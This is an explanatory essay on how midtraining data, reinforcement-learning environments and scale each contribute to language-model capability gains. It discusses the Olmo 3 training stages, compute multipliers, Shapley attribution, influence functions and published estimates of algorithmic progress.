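# Midtraining Data and Reinforcement-Learning Environments as Sources of AI Capability Gains, and How to Separate Them from Scale

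## How targeted training differs from scaling up

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train the model on general text in a very long run, then use shorter stages to turn it into an assistant or an agent that can carry out work on a computer. For years, the dependable way to get a better model was to make the first stage bigger. Developers still do this, but they now also put a great deal of effort into material that trains particular skills, such as synthetic mathematics problems, code, worked reasoning, and practice tasks that a program can grade.

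Models have improved unevenly, with mathematics, programming and cybersecurity ahead of most other fields. This may be because developers aimed their specialised training material at those fields, or because bigger training runs raised ability generally and the improvement showed soonest in fields with checkable answers. Both probably contributed, but their relative contributions matter for predicting what comes next. If scale caused most of the improvement, skill in law or accounting should follow as training runs grow, even if nobody plans for it. If specialised material caused most of it, those fields will improve about as fast as people write material for them.

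Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, because many developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's predictions, but not the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that all the leading open work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers builds on models whose training data is unpublished. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did release the data for Olmo 3, along with its code and intermediate versions, so anyone can follow the 32-billion-weight model from the first stage of training to the last.

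### One model from start to finish

Every stage of training changes the same weights. The stages differ in the text that goes in and in the signal that decides which way the weights move. For Olmo 3 32B they ran in this order:

| Stage | What goes in | Amount | What moves the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion tokens | The actual next token |
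| Midtraining | Filtered web pages and PDFs (about a third), mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs, worked reasoning | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs | The actual next token |
| Context extension | Long documents (a third), midtraining mix (two thirds) | 100 billion tokens | The actual next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with complete answers | 2.25 million examples | The next token of the answer |
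| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers, one better | 200,000 pairs | The better answer over the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a checker | About 105,000 prompts | Scores of the model's own attempts |

The first three stages use the same procedure. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the training program checks which token actually came next. After a batch of about eight million tokens, the program adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more likely. Pretraining does this over a broad corpus and took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic), then another 35 days on 1,024.

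Midtraining used the same procedure as pretraining but on different text, of which about 19% was synthetic mathematics and 20% was code. The team ran the stage twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. The score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 on the team's composite of mathematics benchmarks, from 29.8 to 39.7 on the programming composite, and from 80.6 to 85.7 on multiple-choice questions outside science. Some of that gain probably did not come from the new text. Pretraining stopped while the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, was still about a tenth of its peak, and scores depend heavily on the learning rate, so a final run on ordinary web pages would have helped too. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues usually compare a short run on a candidate dataset with a run of the same length on web text alone. Some of the gain was also lost when the context extension,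 which lengthened the text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, lowered the mathematics composite to 61.4.

Post-training covers everything after that. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict text, but now the model predicts full answers to prompts. Other models wrote most of these answers, including the reasoning. Preference tuning takes two answers to the same prompt, one from a strong model and one from a much weaker related model, and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating a supplied answer, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

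Scale means the amount of training compute, along with the model size and data volume that grow with it. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, gives roughly 10²⁴ FLOP for this model's pretraining and 4 × 10²² for its two midtraining runs together. Midtraining therefore added less than 4% to the scale of the run, so any effect it had on mathematics came mostly from changing what the compute was used for.

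### Where midtraining came from

Developers were using midtraining before its name was settled. IBM's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* dates the stage to 2024, when some developers added a "cool-down" at the end of pretraining to lengthen the model's context, and others added an "annealing" step to bring in high-quality specialised text. "Annealing" refers to lowering the learning rate quickly at the end of a run. The term "mid-training" was in public use by April of that year. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes a custom model for Harvey, a legal software company, to which OpenAI added the equivalent of ten billion tokens of legal material, partly through "domain-specific mid-training".

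Developers then used the word "midtraining" for different things. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them. For Phi-3.5, midtraining meant adding multilingual and long documents. For Yi-Lightning, it meant a transitional period with a controlled shift in the data. For OLMo 2, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it meant a falling learning rate together with a new data mixture. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, 2025) uses the term to cover data distribution, learning-rate schedules and context extension. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* uses it for an added stage of RL.

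Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that midtraining "lacks a standard definition". They define it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes more specialised data with pretraining data. If the mix contains no general text, they call the phase continued pretraining. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, reports that continued pretraining commonly means further training of an existing model, often another company's, while midtraining is a stage that the original developer planned. These definitions can classify the same training differently. To make its coding model Composer 2, the software company Cursor trained the open model Kimi-K2.5 further on a mixture of mostly code, then applied RL. Cursor calls the first step continued pretraining, which fits the usage Wolfe describes,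 but Liu and colleagues' definition would make it midtraining if the mixture included any general text.

Nearly all these usages of "midtraining" involve next-token prediction on a deliberately changed data mix, somewhere between training on the general corpus and post-training. The slides for *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* place midtraining in the cool-down of pretraining and state that most frontier models now include it. Midtraining uses much less data than pretraining. IBM's researchers used 27 billion tokens, while pretraining can use 15 trillion or more.

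Why keep general text in the mix at all? The worry is forgetting: weights that move to fit mathematics can lose some of what they had fitted before. In *PRISM* (2026), for example, the mixture sets general web documents beside mathematics and code expressly to retain pretraining knowledge. Liu and colleagues offer a short derivation of why an intermediate stage helps. They measure forgetting as the rise in the model's prediction error on general text during post-training, and show that

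rise in general error ≤ −η × (summed agreement between the two gradients) + L × η × (target error at the start − lowest possible target error)

where η is the learning rate, L measures how sharply the general error curves, and a gradient is the direction in which an error changes fastest. The first term is harmful when the direction that improves the target task worsens general prediction. The second is large when the model starts post-training far from being able to do the task. Midtraining enters only through the starting point, and a model that has already seen a good deal of code has less distance left to cover. This is an upper limit on forgetting, so a smaller value permits less damage without guaranteeing it; the argument needs experiments behind it.

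### An environment with a failing test

Midtraining text is fixed before the run starts, whereas in RL the model generates most of the text during the run, and the developer supplies a situation and a way to grade the model's attempts. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, define an environment as the set of actions open to the model, plus the surroundings, such as a file system, that determine what those actions do. They define a task as a prompt that states an objective, plus a grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. People in the industry use these words inconsistently, and for coding they often call one repository with one task an "environment".

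For example, a software library that handles dates might crash on 29 February. The environment is an isolated machine with the usual tools and a copy of the library's repository from just before a human fixed the bug, and the prompt describes the crash. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training data for coding agents, represents such a task as a repository state, a problem description and a test suite that judges the outcome. At each step the model chooses an action, such as searching for a file, opening it, changing a line or running the tests, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment then returns what a programmer would see. In a typical attempt, the model finds and reads the relevant file, edits it, runs the tests, gets an error message and revises the edit. When the attempt ends, the grader runs the test suite and gives a score of 1 if the 29 February test, which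 failed before, now passes and the tests that passed before still pass, and 0 otherwise.

A single attempt gives the training system little to learn from, so it has the model try the same task several times. The attempts differ because the model samples its tokens at random. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. The system subtracts that average from each score, giving the successful attempts +0.75 and the failures −0.25, then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method that Olmo 3's RL builds on. Every token in an attempt receives the same credit, so if a successful attempt wasted ten steps reading the wrong files, the update reinforces those steps too. Only repetition over many tasks separates useful habits from accidental ones.

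Subtracting the average score also explains why difficulty matters so much. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and every difference is 0. Such groups give no signal for updating the weights, and Ettinger and colleagues discard them. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 15% with eight attempts and about 73% with 64. This is consistent with what several interviewees told Barber and Denain: they wanted a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested retiring a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, and the Olmo 3 team removed problems that its smaller model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. Awarding partial credit for each test passed can make some very hard tasks usable, since eight failed attempts can still get different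 scores if they pass different numbers of tests. Ettinger and colleagues tried both kinds of score for code.

Whether an environment is good therefore depends on the model and its current stage of training. Developers need tasks of varying difficulty, and new tasks as the old ones become easy.

### Compute, algorithms and data

Midtraining comes before RL, but one model's RL can supply midtraining data for the next. A successful attempt at the date bug leaves a record of searches, edits, error messages and a working fix, and Barber and Denain report that developers put such records into midtraining mixes. In *daVinci-Dev*, an agent worked on tasks with real test suites, and its attempts, including failures, became 3.1 billion tokens of midtraining text. Another 68.6 billion tokens came from code changes on GitHub, which the researchers rearranged to resemble an agent's sequence of steps.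 Olmo 3's midtraining mix contains several billion tokens of reasoning produced by other developers' models. An improvement that appears at midtraining may therefore come partly from earlier RL on another model or at another company.

AI progress is usually divided into gains from compute (more operations), algorithms (a method that gets more out of the same operations and text) and data (different or better text). For example, discarding groups of attempts with identical scores is an algorithmic improvement, and swapping web pages for synthetic mathematics is a data improvement. RL environments complicate this division. They are a form of data, since somebody has to write the tasks and graders, and their content decides which skills the model practises. But they also use compute in a way that text does not, because the model must generate every attempt before learning from it, and the compute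 spent on a single task can cost more than the task itself.

After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued the RL run on the same roughly 105,000 prompts for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 4,700 GPU-days. Midtraining on 200 billion tokens had taken at most about 1,500 GPU-days. The extra RL raised the score on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, from 72.5 to 78.1, and the score on a test of following precise instructions from 47.6 to 68.1. The RL tasks covered both skills. They did not include logic puzzles, yet the score on a puzzle benchmark rose by four points. The programming score barely changed, although the tasks included programming, and the score on graduate-level science questions fell by about a point. The same 4,700 GPU-days spent on different tasks would presumably have produced different gains, even though a simple before-and-after comparison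 would attribute the gains entirely to compute, the only thing that had changed.

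## What it means to credit a gain to data, compute or algorithms

Crediting a gain to one input means comparing two models, and often only one of them exists. If better data raised a score by ten points, a model trained on the old data with the same compute and algorithms would have scored ten points lower. For the extended reinforcement-learning run on Olmo 3, the team had the model from before the run, but no model trained for the same 21 days on different prompts.

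A fair comparison gives each version its own best settings, because a learning rate that suits the old corpus may not suit the new one. A developer who swaps the corpus but keeps the learning rate may blame the data for a poor result that the learning rate caused. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from algorithms. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, an older rule for adjusting weights, was inherently worse for transformers (the network design behind today's language models) than the newer rule Adam. Later work with well-chosen settings found only a very small gap.

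Changing the data also makes the loss, the usual measure of pretraining progress, unreliable. The loss is the model's prediction error on text held back from training. Some corpora are easier to predict than others, so a lower loss on a new corpus may not mean the model is better. Comparing datasets therefore requires a test drawn from neither corpus, such as a set of exam questions, and the result depends on which test is used.

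### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Points on a test are an awkward unit, because five points on one benchmark may be much harder to gain than five on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert such gains into compute. If a model trained with an improvement and compute C reaches a certain score, C′ is the estimated compute that a model trained without the improvement would need to reach the same score. The ratio C′/C is the compute multiplier, which they call the compute-equivalent gain.

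In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains the idea with invented numbers. He supposes that a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. An improvement with a multiplier of 2 would reach 40% for $5 million and 60% for $50 million. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, the improvement shifts every point on the curve left by the same distance.

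Effective compute is the efficiency multiplier times the compute used. A developer who triples efficiency through better data and algorithms, and also uses four times as much compute, has twelve times as much effective compute as before. Credit is easy to assign in this case. On a logarithmic scale, the efficiency gain accounts for 44% of the growth and the extra compute for 56%, regardless of which came first.

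This works only if the multiplier is 3 at every scale. Suppose a new recipe scores the same 20% as Amodei's old one at $1 million but gains 30 points instead of 20 for every tenfold increase in spending. At $1 million its multiplier is 1. At $10 million it scores 50%, for which the old recipe would need about $32 million, so the multiplier is 3.2. At $100 million it scores 80%, for which the old recipe would need $1 billion, so the multiplier is 10. The recipe helps only if the developer scales up, and it also increases the gain from scaling up.

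When the two recipes have different slopes, the multiplier can be defined in two ways that give different values. The new recipe needs about $4.6 million to match the 40% that the old recipe scores at $10 million, a saving of 2.2 times. To match the new recipe's score at $10 million, the old recipe needs about $32 million, or 3.2 times that budget. Davidson and colleagues point out that both definitions are legitimate and that they agree only if the multiplier does not vary with scale.

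Both kinds of improvement exist. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classes layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, as compute-independent because it sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in common use. Replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer made the avoidable part of the loss fall faster with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both designs and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

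The choice of reference model can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which send each token through only some of their weights. Each model is trained on more compute than the last, with no new inventions along the way. The multiplier for these models grows by about 63% a year when the reference is the LSTM, but stays at 2 when the reference is an ordinary transformer.

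The multiplier is also hard to measure in practice. If the old method stops improving before it reaches the new one's score, no amount of compute lets it match that score, and the multiplier is undefined. Just before the old method levels off, the multiplier is enormous, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a large multiplier may only show that extra compute does little on that test. Researchers also train only a few models and have to estimate the curve between them. *LeRoPE* (2026), a study of how transformers encode the order of tokens, joined the scores of its baseline models with straight lines, although neighbouring models differed tenfold or more in compute. Because the true curve sags below such lines, they overstate the compute the baseline needs, and the multiplier comes out too high.

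Effective compute is also misleading when an improvement depends on a larger model, as in distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. This looks like a multiplier of around 30, but it can't be applied to further scaling. If the largest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling it does not let a developer use another 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model trained with 30 times as much. The calculation also usually leaves out the teacher's compute, so part of what looks like a gain from data, as with the reasoning text from other models in Olmo 3's midtraining mix, comes from compute that someone else used.

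### Why the order matters

Better data and more compute often help each other, and then the credit each one gets depends on which came first. Suppose a developer could train four versions of a model, with these scores on some test:

| | Old compute | More compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 20% | 40% |
| Better data | 35% | 70% |

The full gain is 50 points. If the developer improves the data first, the data adds 15 points and the extra compute then adds 35. If the developer increases the compute first, the compute adds 20 points and the data then adds 30. Both accounts describe the same four models correctly, but the data gets 30% of the credit in the first and 60% in the second.

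The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Here there are two orders, so the data gets (15 + 30)/2 = 22.5 points and compute gets (20 + 35)/2 = 27.5. This credits each input with its gain alone plus half of the 15 extra points that appear only when both are present. The data's share of the gain is 45%.

So a statement such as "data produced 45% of the gain" has no definite meaning until its author gives the order or the averaging rule. The Shapley rule has attractive properties, such as shares that always add up to the whole gain, but an average over orders does not answer any particular practical question. The final model would have scored 30 points lower without the better data, and the better data would have added 15 points for a developer who could not afford more compute. The Shapley share of 22.5 points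 divides the credit fairly, but no model in the table gained or lost that amount.

The same problem affects ablations, in which researchers repeat a training run with one ingredient removed to see what it contributed. Removing the better data from the best model lowers its score by 30 points and removing the extra compute lowers it by 35, so the two ablations attribute 65 points to a 50-point gain. Gundlach and colleagues found this kind of double counting when they took a modern transformer and reversed four improvements made since 2017, one at a time. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a combined multiplier of 3.55, but reversing all four at once gave only 1.33. When they included the move from the LSTM, the predicted multiplier was 21.7 and the measured one was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T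 because the other parts no longer fit it.

Whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale used to measure the score. In the table, better data multiplies the score by 1.75 at either level of compute, and more compute doubles it on either dataset. Measured in ratios, there is no interaction and the order makes no difference. But ratios cannot be the right measure everywhere, because a score cannot pass 100%. A common compromise is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Better data raises the log-odds by 0.77 if it comes first and by 1.25 if it comes last, so some of the interaction remains. Data's Shapley share is about 45% whether the gain is measured in percentage points, ratios or log-odds, though the three would not always agree so closely with other scores.

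### Shapley values for image classifiers

Three inputs can be switched from old to new in six orders, and there are eight combinations of old and new inputs. A developer could in principle train a model for each combination, but historical data usually includes only the models with all old or all new inputs. The results for the other six combinations, such as a 2012 design trained with 2021 compute, have to be estimated with a statistical model.

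Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this for ImageNet, a standard test in which a program sorts photographs into categories. They extended an existing collection of 124 image models and fitted the following relationship, where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

accuracy ≈ σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × log(compute)

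D = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × log(number of training images)

C and D are effective compute and effective data on a logarithmic scale. The formula multiplies them, so a shortage of one limits the gain from the other. The year terms represent algorithms, meaning whatever made later models better than earlier ones with the same compute and the same number of images. After fitting the coefficients, Erdil and Besiroglu could predict the accuracy of models that never existed, such as one with 2012 algorithms and much later compute, and average over the six orders.

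The error rate fell by 27.6 percentage points between AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and a large Vision Transformer at the end of the period. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 41.6% of the improvement to algorithms, 43.6% to compute and 14.8% to data. The shares were quite different for other pairs of models. Algorithms accounted for 70.6% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, and 24.9% between ResNeXt-101 and the later BiT-L. Compute usually accounted for between 30% and 50%. Epoch AI's summary of the work rounds the overall shares to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. Repeating the calculation in log-odds changed most shares by only one or two percentage points.

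The fitted formula is therefore a bigger concern here than the averaging rule. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of algorithmic improvement because they had too few models to estimate a changing one. Several different sets of coefficients fitted the data almost equally well, so the researchers had to add mild assumptions about plausible values to keep the estimates stable. They estimate that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

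The definition of data matters even more for targeted training. In this formula, "data" is the number of images. If researchers had replaced a million poor images with a million good ones, the benefit would have appeared in the year terms and been counted as algorithmic progress. Midtraining is mostly a change of that kind. Estimates for language models have the same ambiguity, and many of them measure software progress as a whole and cannot separate the effect of a better corpus from that of a better algorithm.

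### One multiplier for each test

A multiplier applies to the test it was measured on. Davidson and colleagues estimated several for Minerva, which Google made by further training its general model PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, cleaned in a way that preserved the formulas. The multiplier was about 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 67 on a set of university-level science problems. It was 5 on both GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, and the science questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

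Davidson and colleagues say that some of these estimates are implausibly high because the method assumes that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A cruder comparison avoids that assumption. On MATH, a Minerva with 8 billion weights beat a PaLM with 540 billion that had taken roughly 67 times as much compute to train, so the multiplier was above 67. On the two easier tests, a 62-billion-weight Minerva did slightly worse than the same PaLM, which had taken about nine times as much compute, so the multiplier was below 9. The largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, which inflates Minerva's multiplier on all of these tests, but the multiplier from the same papers was still at least seven times as large on MATH as on either easier test.

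The gap between tests can be wider. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the instruction-following training OpenAI used for InstructGPT had a multiplier above 3,900 on how often people preferred its answers, which is close to what the training optimised. The multiplier was above 130 on a few tests of truthfulness and summarisation, and many other language tests showed no gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a multiplier of roughly 10 on mathematics and science benchmarks for reasoning training, which is largely RL on problems with checkable answers. It found hardly any improvement on creative writing or on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can guess where a photograph was taken.

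Developers who aim their data at mathematics should expect a pattern like this. It also means that a dataset has no single multiplier. The figure depends on which tests are chosen and how they are weighted, and a set with more mathematics will make mathematical data look better. Amodei concedes that numbers from the scaling curve are "a crude average that ignores a lot of details". Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured a larger multiplier for data than for model design, but they used fairly easy multiple-choice questions and expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers.

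How much credit each source gets depends on the level of performance as well as the subject. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. Early methods could reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later improvements appear to have saved little. Those early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so algorithms get almost all the credit. For the same reason, a study of targeted training that reports results only on the hardest competition problems will tend to make scale look unimportant.

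### Tracing an answer to training examples

Another line of research, training-data attribution, tries to identify the examples that shaped a particular output of a single trained model. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this takes far too much compute to repeat for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces their use on neural networks to Koh and Liang (2017).

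The calculation considers what would happen if one training example z counted very slightly more during training. For a quantity f that depends on the model's weights, such as the probability of a correct answer, the influence of z is

influence of z on f = −(gradient of f)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z)

The last factor describes how z pushes on the weights. H measures how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights, and its inverse converts that push into how far the weights would move, given the pull of all the other examples. The gradient of f then gives the effect of that movement on the answer. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it, for example by treating each layer separately.

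Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied this to supervised fine-tuning in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For f they used the average log-probability of 100 correct answers, because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Hard examples in both mathematics and code had more influence on mathematics than easy ones. Hard mathematics problems also helped code more than easy ones did, but easy programming tasks helped it most.

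The team then tested the finding by replacing easy mathematics problems in the training set with hard ones, replacing hard programming tasks with easy ones, and training again. The score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 10% to 20%, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain there is three more problems solved, and the programming gain is about six problems in 400. Both scores rose, as predicted from the influence scores, but the gains are small enough that chance could have played a large part.

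Researchers do not agree on the best way to attribute a model's outputs to its training data, which Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call a "fundamental open problem" in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They adjust a trained model slightly towards and then away from a piece of text that it generated, and see which training examples it then predicts better or worse. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of methods may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

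Even a perfect influence method could not separate the effect of data from that of scale. An influence score measures the effect of slightly changing one example's weight, with model size and training compute held fixed, so it does not measure the effect of compute. Adding up scores can also understate what a group of examples contributed, because many of them may be redundant. Each of a thousand similar algebra solutions might have almost no influence, since the other 999 would make up for its loss, yet removing all of them could ruin the model's algebra. Finding out what a whole midtraining mix contributed, or whether a larger model would have managed without it, requires training the comparison model.

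## Estimates from released models

Outsiders can't train the comparison models that would show what data or compute contributed, but they can study the hundreds of models that developers have released. Nearly all of these have a release date and some test scores, and many have a published or estimated figure for training compute. If a 2025 model beats a 2023 model that used the same compute, something other than compute got better. Researchers subtract the improvement that extra compute explains and call the remainder algorithmic progress. It is also called software progress, because it includes any benefit from better data. They usually state it as a compute multiplier per year.

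### Less compute for the same score

The simplest method is to pick a score and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model.

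Across 12 score levels, the yearly compute saving ranged from about 2 times to about 30,000 times. The median was 16, and Scher's weighted average was about 60. The most extreme figures come from models released close together. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after xAI's Grok 3 and matched its score with far less estimated compute. That gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because software improved tenfold in a week.

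Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued in the comments that two such extravagant models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were responsible for the result. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the median was still 16 and the average was 44. Shah withdrew that claim but still thought the method unreliable, because the results spanned a wide range and changed with choices that should not matter much.

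Scher says this measures how fast followers catch up, which may be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower can train on text generated by the model that first reached that level of capability.

### Fitting one equation to all the models

The alternative is to fit a single equation relating compute, date and capability, which avoids having to choose a score. As *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains, this averages over many performance levels, but it needs a lot of good data and assumes a particular shape for the scaling curve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used

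loss = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no amount of scaling removes. The terms q_N and q_D represent software: how much use a model gets out of each weight and each token. They grow at a constant rate with the calendar. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year.

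This covered pretraining only. For finished models, loss is a poor measure and benchmarks are awkward, because a benchmark that separated the models of 2023 is usually too easy for those of 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score of model m on test t = σ(α_t × (C_m − D_t))

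where C_m is the model's capability, D_t is the test's difficulty, α_t sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took overlapping sets of tests, the researchers could fit all the capabilities and difficulties together, from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI keeps a rescaled version up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

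To divide that rise between compute and software, the team assumed that capability grows with the natural logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from families of models that share a recipe and differ in size, so that software stays fixed while compute varies. Three families, all from Meta, had enough data: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units.

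With k fixed, each model's b is the capability its compute does not explain. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. These figures are fairly consistent with measured compute growth. If software accounted for 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained each year, compute had to account for the other 0.25, which would take compute growth of about 4.5 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts actual growth for the largest models at about 5 times a year.

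The trouble is that k sits in the exponent, so small differences in it matter a great deal. It was 0.20 for LLaMA 2 but only 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. If compute buys less, software must have done more to produce the same scores. The team also tried several other methods:

| Method | Multiplier per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| k from LLaMA | 5 | 2 to 10 |
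| k from LLaMA 2 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| k from LLaMA 3.1 | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| Average k of the three families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| k from all models together | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Falling compute for a fixed capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |

Estimating k from all models together credits compute with software improvements that arrived at the same time, which is why that multiplier is low. A regression on compute and date has to separate their effects even though the largest models were mostly also the newest.

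The main estimate excludes distilled models because Ho and colleagues wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run alone. Scher calls the exclusion unprincipled because followers will in practice use whatever models exist. This objection is good if the question is how fast other developers catch up, but weaker if the question is what the leading developer could do next. The exclusion is also incomplete because developers seldom disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues suspect that even OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Including distilled models made little difference to the total, giving a multiplier of about 5.

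### The spread of estimates

Anson Ho, who led both papers, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in February 2026. Including error bars, the estimates ranged from about 1.1× to 300× per year. Ho's own guess, after accounting for all training compute, was 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though Ho warned that it might change from day to day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found in October that sources still differed by an order of magnitude.

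Ho bases the estimate of "several times a year" partly on a direct comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as its GPT-3, from 2020, and does much better on MMLU. Ho used the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to work out how much compute would have closed the gap, and got a rate of 2 to 5 times a year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of between a few dozen and a few thousand. The comparison needs no correction for different compute budgets, but it covers one pair of models on one exam, and the estimate includes the effects of every difference between the two recipes.

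Ho also points out that quite different methods all give fast rates. I put less weight on this than Ho does, because several of the studies rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates and would share any errors in them.

### Some laboratories have better software

The 2024 equation assumes that every developer has the same software quality on a given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that this is hard to believe and that differences between developers need not average out, because developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If developers with the best software also train on the most data, the equation attributes some gains from software to data, and its estimate of progress is too low. If developers with weaker software scale up to compensate, the estimate is too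 high. In Whitfill's simulation, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

Whitfill has some evidence that the estimate is actually too high. The exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, was about 0.37 in experiments that held algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The estimated growth rate of software is a yearly gain divided by β, so a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate this way would reduce a multiplier of 3 a year to about 1.13. Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons; the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. Ho nevertheless called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

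Developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a similar equation to 809 models, with a separate term for each major developer. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Developers of smaller models tended to be more efficient, which would make progress look too fast, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

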